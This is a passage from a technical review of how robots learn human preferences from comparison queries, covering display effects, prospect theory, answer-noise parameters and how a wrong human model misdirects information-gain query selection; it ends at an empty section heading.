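Displays probably differ in which features they conceal. People seem able to judge speed on video, at least when they only have to say whether a robot is too slow or too fast. It is less certain that they can judge distance. A monitor gives few of the depth cues that people have in a room, and virtual reality restores many of them but may make people want more space. Force is invisible on any screen, so viewers can only guess it from the sound, the speed of the arm or the way skin and cloth give way. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, two-thirds of the people who used plain videos overlooked contact force altogether.

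A hidden feature affects people's answers differently from a poor picture that makes people less reliable. Suppose a robot presses a cup into a person's hand, and the person's reward falls by 0.5 for each second and by 0.4 for each newton of force. A quick handover takes 5 seconds and presses with 10 newtons, for a reward of −6.5. A gentle one takes 7 seconds and presses with 4 newtons, for a reward of −5.1. With the real arm and β = 1, the person chooses the gentle handover 80% of the time.

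The table compares this query and two simpler ones on the real arm, a blurred video and a sharp video. The blurred video lowers β to 0.25, while the sharp video leaves β at 1 but doesn't show force.

| Query | Choice counted | Real arm | Video that lowers β | Video that hides force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same force, 2 seconds apart | Quicker | 73% | 56% | 73% |
| Same duration, 5 newtons apart | Gentler | 88% | 62% | 50% |
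| Quick or gentle handover | Gentle | 80% | 59% | 27% |

Lowering β moves the answers to every query towards a 50–50 split but never reverses the majority. Hiding force from the viewer doesn't change the answers to the first query and splits them evenly on the second. On the third, it reverses the majority, so viewers are as decisive as before but favour the wrong handover.

The difference would show in how often a person's answers match across displays. On the third query, answers to the real arm would match answers to the blurred video 55% of the time, but would match answers to the video without force only 36% of the time. Boltzmann noise alone cannot lower agreement below 50%. The 69% average agreement in the navigation experiment does not rule out such reversals, because it combines all kinds of query. If they occurred, they should appear in queries where one route was shorter and the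 other gave the person more room.

The two faults also cause different errors in what the robot learns. If the robot assumes β = 1 but the video lowers β to 0.25, it will learn weights of 0.125 per second and 0.1 per newton. Both are a quarter of their true size, so the robot will still rank every handover correctly. If the video hides force, the robot will learn the right weight for time but a weight of zero for force. Because it can measure the force itself and the person's answers don't depend on it, the robot will infer that the person does not mind being pushed.

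A display can also weaken a feature without hiding it. If people looking at a monitor perceive only half the difference in clearance between two routes, the robot will learn half the true weight for clearance and the full weight for path length. It would then choose shorter routes that pass closer to people. Answers in the navigation experiment shifted in this direction on video. A lower β could not produce that shift, because it would shrink both weights by the same factor.

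## What happens when people differ in their attitude to risk?

A robot can carry out the same plan twice and get different results. A quick handover may go well nineteen times and spill the coffee the twentieth. To apply the Boltzmann-rational model to such plans, designers usually replace the reward with the expected reward: they multiply the reward of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The odds of choosing the better plan over the worse one are then

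exp(β × difference in expected reward).

Neither β nor the difference can be negative, so these odds never fall below 1 to 1. If most people choose the plan with the lower expected reward, no value of β will make the model predict that.

### The tower that usually falls

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a task that exposes this limit. A person and a robot arm stack five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower takes more work, earns 20 points and never falls. The unstable tower earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80% of the time and then earns nothing, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab. The unstable tower therefore averages 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, one more than the stable tower.

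If points are the reward, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that 27% of people will choose the stable tower at β = 1. It can predict at most 50%, at β = 0. In person, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the Stanford AI Lab reports 84% from preliminary studies.

### How cumulative prospect theory works

To explain such choices, Kwon and colleagues turned to cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The theory can keep the Boltzmann formula but changes what goes into it. People judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as the points they already have. A curve then converts the gain or loss x into a subjective value:

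v(x) = xᵃ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵇ for losses.

Exponents below 1 flatten the curve, so each additional point counts for less. With a = 0.88, 105 points are worth 4.3 times as much as 20 points, instead of 5.25 times. The number λ measures loss aversion. With λ = 2, losing 10 points hurts twice as much as winning 10 points pleases.

People also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. For a gain with probability p, the theory replaces p with the weight

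w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Losses use the same formula with another number, δ, in place of γ. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as 13% and a 95% chance counts as only 79%. The theory is called cumulative because, when there are several possible gains, it applies the formula to the chance of doing at least as well as each one. A gain's weight is the formula's result for that gain minus its result for the next larger gain.

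Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

These estimates make the wrong prediction for the towers. The stable tower has a value of 20^0.88 = 14.0. The 20% chance of success counts as 26%, so the unstable tower has a value of 0.26 × 105^0.88 = 15.7. The flattened curve makes the 105 points less attractive, but the inflated chance of winning them outweighs this effect. Cumulative prospect theory can predict a majority for the stable tower only with other parameters. If γ stays at 0.61, for example, a has to be below 0.81.

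The 1992 medians need not hold for every group or task. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites later averages for λ of 1.31 across 17 studies of lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 across 33 studies of consumer choice.

A robot also can't measure a user's caution once and apply the result to every choice. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. How cautious the students were about likely gains barely predicted how cautious they were about likely losses. Their answers were noisy too, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the sums they considered equivalent to the same gamble in different sessions.

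### How well the theory fits

In the first experiment by Kwon and colleagues, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. The researchers varied what they told participants about these odds, and sometimes gave them only eight seconds to answer.

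Most people chose to stop in every version, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the light rarely turned red. In that case, prospect theory fitted their choices much better than the Boltzmann-rational model did, by treating people as if they overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. The two models fitted equally well when the light usually turned red.

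People may have been thinking about more than the ticket. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, so a driver who cares only about money should accelerate if the late fee is more than that. With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory raises the threshold to about $41. But someone who also worries about a crash, or dislikes breaking the law, might stop even if the late fee were $100, without distorting any probability.

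For the towers, 50 people answered online after watching five videos of each type. All five stable towers stood, as did one of the five unstable ones. The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the divergence between its predicted shares and the observed shares, so a lower score is better. The Boltzmann-rational model scored −1.3, which is about the score for predicting an even split if 84% of people choose the stable tower. Prospect theory scored −8.7, which puts its prediction within a percentage point of the observed share.

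Such a close fit is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same choices. The towers involve no losses, so prospect theory has three adjustable numbers here: a, γ and the rationality coefficient. The data consist of a single share, and the model could have matched almost any value of it.

The significance tests don't help. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 sets of parameters to fit each model. Their test for the online towers has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter sets, not the 50 people. It therefore measures how much the fitting procedure's results vary, and drawing more parameter sets would have produced a smaller p-value without any new data from people.

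The in-person experiment tested ten members of the Stanford community. They practised with the robot ten times, then built one tower with a robot that modelled them as Boltzmann-rational and one with a robot that used prospect theory. The first robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. People finished significantly faster with the second robot. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, but that difference (t = 2.24) falls just short of the 2.26 needed for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level with ten people.

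These gains come from predicting the more popular tower. Any model that did so would have produced them, even one that only counted which tower people had built before, because the robot would have reached for the same cups.

### Other explanations for the safe choice

A flattened value curve, which economists call concave utility, is enough to explain the tower results. If a is 0.88 and people treat the 20% chance as exactly 20%, the stable tower is worth 14.0 and the unstable one 12.0. Even a = 0.97 makes the stable tower worth more. The results rule out points as the reward, but they are consistent with the Boltzmann-rational model if the reward is the curved value.

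People may also have misjudged the odds slightly. The stable tower is the better choice if the unstable one succeeds less than 19% of the time, and five videos are too few to tell 19% from 20%. In-person participants learned the odds from practice, and someone who built five unstable towers had a one-in-three chance of seeing all of them fall.

The safe choice also isn't clearly a mistake for someone who builds only a few towers. A person who builds twelve unstable towers does better on average than a person who builds twelve stable ones, but beats them only 44% of the time.

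One way to separate concave utility from probability weighting is to reduce both chances of success by the same factor. Suppose a faulty gripper ruins three-quarters of all attempts, so the stable tower succeeds 25% of the time and the unstable one 5%. For someone with concave utility and undistorted probabilities, each tower's value falls to a quarter of what it was, so the preferred tower stays the same. The table shows the result for someone with a = 0.7 and γ = 0.61.

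| Chances of success (stable, unstable) | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 20% | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| 25%, 5% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

This person switches to the unstable tower because, when the stable tower's chance of success drops from certainty to 25%, the weight they give it falls by more than the weight they give the unstable tower.

Better evidence for weighting comes from an experiment in an appendix, where Kwon and colleagues had 17 people play two maze games. Players could see the rewards in two versions of each maze but didn't know which version they were in. There was a 95% chance it was the first and a 5% chance it was the second. The researchers fitted each person's parameters on one game and tested them on the other, so extra parameters gave no automatic advantage. Prospect theory predicted the new choices significantly better.

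In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players passed up a sure reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Concave utility cannot explain that choice, because it never makes a gamble more attractive than getting its average payoff for certain. Yet 15 of the 17 avoided a route that paid 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 10, and took about 0.9 instead. The 1992 estimates, which fail on the towers, predict the majority choice in both cases. However, 12 out of 17 is not significantly more than half. Players also had only two minutes per game, so some may have reacted to the large numbers without working out the odds.

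### Choosing paths with stated risks

In both the towers and the driving scenario, people were asked what they themselves would do in a single step. A few experiments have used choices that are closer to trajectories. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to choose between three paths through a supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paths took 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and the shorter ones passed more sick people. Participants made nine such choices and saw the chance that each sick person would cough at them.

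Suresh and colleagues conclude that prospect theory described the choices better than expected risk or conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. But under their scoring method, prospect theory could not score worse than the other two. They measured how far each person's choices were from three patterns: expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. They scored expected risk by its distance from the first pattern, conditional value at risk by the closer of the first two, and prospect theory by the closest of all three.

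Their comparison with a questionnaire does not have this problem. The amount of risk people said they took in daily life did not correlate with the paths they chose, so a robot can't replace risky queries with a few questions about personality. However, participants were imagining their own shopping trip and might judge a robot's path differently.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany about a self-driving car. Each participant slid the car left or right between two other road users, while red bars showed the chance of hitting either one. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, but people moved the car away from vehicles with more passengers. They did so even when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, although moving off centre increased their own risk. In a follow-up, 92%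 of participants correctly said that the middle was safest.

So people can answer questions about a robot's risks when they can see the risks. But their answers are consistent with the expected-reward model. Someone who wanted to minimise the expected number of deaths would also steer away from the fuller car, so a robot could learn this preference by adding the number of passengers as a feature.

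In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people held the handle of a robot that either helped them reach a target or pushed them sideways. A screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%, and before each reach they could relax or brace. Five people braced almost regardless of the chance of a push, while the other five braced more often as it rose.

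Lin and colleagues describe the first group as strongly risk-averse, but these people may not have minded the effort. One participant said that the extra effort was "not a concern". If success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the effort of bracing reduces the reward by C, then the expected reward for bracing exceeds that for relaxing by 2p − C, where p is the chance of a push. Anyone whose C is below 0.2 would therefore maximise expected reward by bracing even when p is 10%.

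The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the log odds of bracing are β(2p − C), which rise linearly with p. This is a logistic regression, and when Lin and colleagues fitted one to each person's choices, it did about as well as prospect theory. Prospect theory's parameters also changed considerably with the starting values of the fit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond differently to the same stated risk, but it gives no reason to abandon expected reward.

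### When a clip shows only one outcome

Preference queries rarely state any risk. They show one outcome of each plan, and viewers have to imagine the others. Suppose a slow handover takes 8 seconds and never spills, while a quick one takes 4 seconds and spills 5% of the time. Each second lowers the person's reward by 0.5, and a spill lowers it by 20. The slow handover is worth −4 and the quick one −2 − 0.05 × 20 = −3, so a person who knows the odds should choose the quick one 73% of the time at β = 1.

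Now suppose the clip shows the quick handover going well. The table shows how the answer depends on what the viewer imagines. The third row applies the 1992 weighting for losses to the spill but leaves the value curve straight.

| What the viewer has in mind | Value of quick handover | Share choosing quick |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the clip shows | −2 | 88% |
| A 5% chance of a spill | −3 | 73% |
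| A 5% chance that feels like 11% | −4.2 | 44% |
| A 20% chance of a spill | −6 | 12% |

If the clip happened to show a spill, a viewer who judged only what they saw would almost never choose the quick handover. Viewers can therefore choose or reject the same plan depending on which run the robot recorded.

The robot may also attribute the person's answer to the wrong feature. If the viewer imagines a 20% chance of a spill, but the robot sees only that one clip lasted 4 seconds and the other 8, the robot will learn that each second adds 0.5 to the reward and conclude that this person enjoys waiting for coffee. The same problem arises in Dandekar and colleagues' cliff-road example, where the answer depended on how skilled the viewer believed the car to be.

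People might want a self-driving car to be more careful than they are because they imagine failures. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 people driving in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. On average, the participants preferred a more defensive style than their own.

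They didn't realise this. On each task, 80% to 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. A robot that copied a user's driving would therefore often be too aggressive for that user, who might still describe the ideal car as one that drives like them.

The evidence that people generally prefer caution is limited. The statistical test treated each person's ratings on four tasks as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 15 people. The preference for a more defensive style was significant on only two of the tasks, and on another, people tended to choose a style more aggressive than their own. People may also prefer a defensive ride because it is more comfortable, whatever they think about the chance of a crash.

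Passengers' trust in a self-driving car seems to affect how they want it to drive, as one would expect if they imagine it failing. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a separate study, by Nojoumian and Craig, in which people who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving, with no significant difference in aggressiveness between the two. But people who trust the technology may differ from others in many ways, so the result doesn't show that imagined failures are the reason.

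### Learning a person's attitude to risk

A robot can try to learn a person's attitude to risk together with the reward. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) learned both from people's driving rather than from preference queries. Its model assumes that a person considers a range of probabilities plausible and judges each plan by its expected cost under the worst of them. Someone who considers only the true probabilities therefore judges plans by their ordinary expected cost, while someone who considers every set of probabilities plausible judges them by their worst outcome. The Boltzmann formula then turns these judgments into choice probabilities.

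Ten people followed an erratic car in a simulator as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car randomly sped up, slowed down, changed lanes or did nothing. The researchers fitted the risk-sensitive model to one minute of driving and tested it on the next. For one very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the model's error in predicting the following distance was 22% lower than that of a model that assumed drivers minimize expected cost. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind, the error was only 2.6% lower.

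The two models learned almost the same reward weights for the cautious driver, so changing the weights could not have produced the same improvement. The models differed in the probabilities they used. The driver behaved as if the car ahead would brake 50% to 85% of the time, although it braked only 30% of the time. Nobody had told participants the true figure, so this driver may have misjudged the odds rather than been especially averse to risk. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the next minute of driving, but it would matter if the robot could correct the mistake by stating the odds.

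Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to preference queries in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and ran each possible action 50 times to find out how often it led to collisions, detours and other outcomes. Simulated users then compared the actions. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated their risk parameters along with the reward chose better actions than one that assumed they followed expected reward. The second learner's choices stayed worse even with more answers. When the users did follow expected reward, this simpler learner did best, because estimating the additional parameters made learning less efficient.

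A learner that assumes people judge plans by expected reward can mistake a person's attitude to risk for a strong dislike of the outcome. In the coffee example, suppose the person treats a 5% chance of a spill as 11%, as in the third row of the table. The learner treats it as 5%, so it explains the same answers by raising the penalty for a spill from 20 to about 45. The higher penalty also works for other plans with a 5% chance of a spill. But the person treats a 50% chance as 45%, so the learner will greatly overestimate how much they want to avoid it. It will accept up to 45 extra seconds to avoid a 50% chance of a spill, when the person would accept only 18.

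Asking about both probabilities would expose the error, because the answers would imply a spill penalty of 45 at one probability and 18 at the other. No published experiment appears to have done this with real people comparing robot trajectories, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work.

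## How does a wrong answer model mislead the choice of the next question?

A robot that learns from preference queries uses its answer model to predict which query will teach it the most, and then to interpret the answer. A wrong model can therefore distort both the evidence the robot collects and the conclusions it draws.

The usual way to predict how much a query will teach is information gain, which *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes as standard for preference learning. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the robot knew the person's reward:

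information gain = H(average p) − average H(p).

Here p is the probability that the person chooses the first option if a particular reward is the true one. The averages cover all the rewards that the robot still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. H measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of an answer to a two-option query is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term of the information gain is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is large when even someone who knew the reward couldn't predict the answer, as when the two options are nearly tied. In a good query, the possible rewards lead to different answers, and each reward makes its answer nearly certain.

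β affects both terms, because p depends on it. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. Under one, motion A is better than motion B by 1, and under the other, B is better by 1. The first term is then 1 bit whatever the value of β. If the robot assumes β = 3, it expects the person to choose the better motion 95% of the time. The second term is 0.28 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 bits, and one answer makes the robot 95% sure of the reward. But if the person's β is 1, they choose the better motion only 73% of the time. The answer carries 0.16 bits and warrants a confidence of 73%.

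A wrong β can also change which query the robot picks. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to four rewards and can ask either of two queries.

| Query | Information gain at β = 10 | Information gain at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine: two rewards favour A by 0.5 and two favour B by 0.5 | 0.94 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Coarse: one reward favours A by 4 and three favour B by 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.70 bits |

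A robot that assumes β = 10 asks the fine query. If the person's β is 1, the answer gives 0.04 bits of information, whereas the coarse query would have given 0.70. The opposite mistake loses much less information. A robot that assumes β = 1 asks the coarse query, and if the person's β is 10, the answer gives 0.81 bits instead of 0.94. Overestimating β therefore leads a robot to ask about near-ties, where people's answers are least reliable.

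### Does information gain produce easier questions?

Sadigh and colleagues (2017) used an older criterion called volume removal. The robot picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the rewards it is considering. With two options, it picks the query whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. This criterion leaves out the second term of the information gain, so the robot can't distinguish a query that only it can't answer from one that the person can't answer either.

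Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that, because of this flaw, the best possible query under volume removal shows the same motion twice. The predicted answer is exactly 50–50 under every reward, so the query's information gain is zero. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually settles on a different one that is only locally optimal. Even that query may be hard to answer. For example, to learn how fast a robot should reach for a plate, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal might select a query comparing 4.9 and 5.1.

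Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria with real participants. Fifteen people answered queries about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered queries about a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. In each task, participants answered 15 queries from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each query. After each query, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

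People found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced more pairs that people could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end of these two tasks, participants compared a motion optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence that information gain finds questions that suit people, because the participants answered no randomly chosen queries. In the paper's simulations, information gain caused far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random selection. Much of its advantage over volume removal with people may come from avoiding nearly identical pairs.

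Information gain also depends on the assumed answer model's estimate of how easy a query is, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits their method. Their formula leaves out β, which fixes it at 1 for every participant. A person who answers less reliably than β = 1 implies will get queries with options too similar for them to tell apart.

A wrong answer model can also make the robot stop asking at the wrong time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should stop once every query's cost exceeds its information gain. In the example with two rewards, suppose each query has a cost of 0.05 bits. A robot that assumes β = 3 stops after two matching answers, 99.8% sure of the reward. If the person's β is 1, a robot with the right β would be only 88% sure after those answers and would ask again.

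### What one careless answer can do

The Boltzmann-rational model treats a mistake on an easy query as almost impossible, so a single mistake can badly distort the robot's estimate of the reward. Suppose β times the reward difference between two motions is 6 and the person picks the worse one. The robot treats the answer as evidence favouring a reward that reverses this difference over the true reward, by about 400 to 1. If its model allows for 5% of answers being random, the ratio is only about 36 to 1.

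Suppose the person answers 5% of queries at random and the product is 1 on every query after a lapse. The robot then needs about 14 more answers on average to cancel the lapse if it uses the plain model, and about 9 if its model allows for random answers. Choosing queries by information gain makes the problem more likely, because it favours queries where the possible rewards predict very different answers, and a lapse has the most effect on those queries.

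*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an influential test of such mistakes, used a program as a simulated teacher. Two learning algorithms trained simulated walking figures and robot arms from the program's answers. One version of the program always preferred the clip with the higher reward. Each of the others departed from this ideal in one way: it gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, followed the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, gave more weight to the end of a clip, skipped queries when both clips were poor, or called similar clips equal.

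Both algorithms interpreted the answers with the Boltzmann formula. They did well with teachers that skipped queries or called clips equal, and on a four-legged walker these answers were more useful than perfect ones. They often did poorly with the teacher that made mistakes 10% of the time and with the Boltzmann-rational teacher, even though the Boltzmann-rational teacher's answers had the form that the algorithms assumed. An algorithm can therefore do poorly when answers are very noisy, even if its answer model has the right form.

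Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model to treat each answer as slightly less than certain. Smoothing resembles allowing for random answers, but it did not help. The 36-to-1 calculation shows how much less a lapse should count under a better model, but it may be harder to train a neural network to benefit from this.

The four-legged walker learned most from queries where the predicted answer was most uncertain or where several reward models disagreed, even though the teacher called more of these pairs equal than pairs chosen by other methods. A near-tie can therefore be useful if the person can answer that the two options are equal.

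*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five of these simulated errors to a task in which users label single clips, and in one test draws the type of error at random for each label. Real users may err more consistently. Someone who overlooks force will do so in every query where force matters, and the robot may choose many such queries.

### Setting β in advance

Many systems still use one β for everyone, although people differ in how consistently they answer. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) describes β = 1 as a typical noise level. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own β, but they set these to the same value unless the robot has told the person what to look at. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models,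 points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

In simulated grid worlds with randomly chosen queries, Ghosal and colleagues compared a robot that assumed β = 1 with one that knew the simulated person's β. Assuming β = 1 did serious harm when the person was noisier than that, and much less when the person was more reliable.

This asymmetry follows from the model's mathematics. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits their answers at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the robot assumes. If they make a mistake, the probability the robot assigns to that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to underestimate β rather than overestimate it when they can't measure it.

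That advice is less safe when the robot also chooses what to ask. In another simulation, the robot could request a comparison, ask for a demonstration, or show a motion and let the person stop it. The simulated people were very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for all three kinds of feedback underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and using the right values to choose the questions made a large difference. In a second case, the robot overestimated β for all three, and the right values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

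Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, but people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. Fitting β separately to each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons. The gain was especially large when the robot selected from both kinds of feedback.

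Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing, with real participants, that a wrong β leads to worse questions. But it tests the choice between a comparison and a demonstration, and a robot that chooses well between those may still pick the wrong pair of motions to compare. The fitted β values also changed both how the robot selected questions and how it interpreted the answers, so the design can't separate the two effects.

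Knowing the right β does not always help. Narcomey and colleagues trained neural networks to identify a simulated user's preferences from ten answers about a robot setting a table. A network trained on answers with β = 10 identified all of a user's preferences 65% of the time when the test answers also had β = 10, but only 22% of the time when the test answers were noisier, with β = 1. A network trained on answers with β = 1 managed only 13% on those noisier answers. The drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from the noise itself, and training on equally noisy answers only made it harder for the network to learn.

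### Noise slows learning, but bias misdirects it

In the handover example from the comparison of displays, the person prefers the gentle handover to the quick one by 1.4, because 6 newtons less force matters more to them than 2 extra seconds. Suppose the robot is unsure whether it is dealing with this person or a hurried one. The hurried person dislikes each second by 1 and each newton by only 0.1, so they prefer the quick handover by 1.4.

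The robot assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds. The table shows the robot's odds after ten typical answers to this query, for each way of showing the handovers.

| Display | Share choosing gentle | Robot's odds after ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, β = 1 | 80% | About 4,700 to 1 for the true reward |
| Blurred video, β = 0.25 | 59% | About 11 to 1 for the true reward |
| Sharp video that hides force | 27% | About 650 to 1 for the wrong reward |

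With the blurred video, the ten answers warrant odds of only 1.8 to 1, so the robot is too confident. More answers will still lead it to the true reward, but they will not do so with the video that hides force.

Choosing queries by information gain makes the damage from the hidden force worse. The robot could instead ask about two handovers with the same force but different durations. Viewers can judge these correctly, and if the durations differ by 2 seconds, their answers would slowly lead the robot to the true reward. But both kinds of person prefer the quicker handover, so the expected information gain from this query is only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the query where force matters. The robot will therefore choose the force query every time, whatever the earlier answers were. The algorithm selects queries whose answers should reveal how much the person minds force, and those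 are the answers that the video makes misleading. A robot that alternated between the two queries would still go wrong, but less than half as fast.

In simulations, unmodelled bias can badly mislead a robot about what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann answers with β = 10. Whether the robot knew the bias affected the results far more than which bias the person had. One short-sighted simulated person headed for a small nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further away. The robot that assumed Boltzmann answers inferred that the two rewards were almost equally good.

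Fitting β helps with some biases but not others. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations from people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, a fitted β led to better rewards than β = 1. It made no difference for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that had a correct model of the bias. In the experiment by Tung and colleagues, the same kind of lasting error occurred when a robot modeled risk-averse simulated users as maximizing expected reward.

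*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also shows, in simulations, that noisier answers slow learning, while a wrong assumption about the form of the reward can stall it. With noisier answers, the robot needed more queries, but choosing them actively helped even more. A robot that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10% of preferences, whereas one with a more flexible reward model kept improving.

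The same work describes another way that information gain can lead to poor questions. If there are many features, the robot may know almost nothing about some kinds of motion, and the rewards it considers possible will assign them different values. Information gain can favor questions about these motions because of those differences, even if the answers would do little to improve the robot's predictions about other motions.

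The best evidence from real participants concerns a wrong starting belief rather than a wrong β. Merker and colleagues studied robots that begin with demonstrations in which the person neglected a feature, such as the distance to a bystander. These demonstrations mislead the robot about that feature, so it has to use its first queries to correct the error. In simulation, a robot found better motions when it discarded what it had learned about the neglected features and assumed that irrelevant features had weights near zero. Its advantage averaged 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten.

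Twelve people with assigned goals, such as keeping the mug upright, then answered queries for a simulated arm carrying coffee. The corrected starting belief again led to significantly better rewards after ten queries. But the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, which it would normally have to infer. The starting belief also affects how the robot interprets answers, so the result does not show how much of the harm came from worse questions. To measure that, a researcher could choose the queries using the misleading belief and interpret the answers using the corrected one.

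### How much can a small error in the model matter?

Every answer model is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities of every action match and grows as the difference between them increases.

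They first show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. However, this person would have to be very strange, departing from the model only at the exact actions in the data and hardly ever taking actions just beside those.

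The second result is more reassuring. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some fixed amount c, as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again later. If this holds for both the person and the model, then on average

squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the person and the model.

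Halving the error in the model then halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward. Hong and colleagues checked this in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. In one test, they trained a program to imitate ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and no small error in the model caused a huge error in the reward.

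The guarantee does not directly apply to preference queries. An answer about two handovers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the robot raises its weights for time and tilt without changing this difference, the probability of the answer stays the same, so there is no curvature in that direction and c is zero. A varied set of queries could supply the missing curvature, but the theorem requires it for each choice.

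The guarantee also averages over situations that arise from the person's own behaviour, whereas a robot that uses information gain picks the situations itself, using the wrong model. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how a wrong model affects experiments in general when it is also used to choose the data. In one of their examples, the true relationship is a curve but the learner fits a straight line. The most informative points for a straight line are at the two ends of the range, because they determine its slope most precisely. A line through the ends of this curve runs too low in the middle, where the learner has no data to reveal the error.

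Suppose a robot carrying coffee assumes that every degree of tilt matters equally to a person, who in fact doesn't mind a tilt of up to ten degrees but strongly dislikes anything beyond that. Queries that compare very different tilts would seem the most informative to the robot, and it would conclude from the answers that the person also minds small tilts.

Tang and colleagues show that the harm from a wrong model depends on whether the chosen data push the learner's estimate in the same direction as the model's error or against it. In their simulations, learners predicted better when they considered this direction and favored typical situations, as well as information gain, than when they used information gain alone. In one simulation, a learner with a wrong model had to locate sources of sound. When it chose measurements by information gain alone, its predictions got slightly worse as it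 collected more data.

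## Which remedies have worked with real users?

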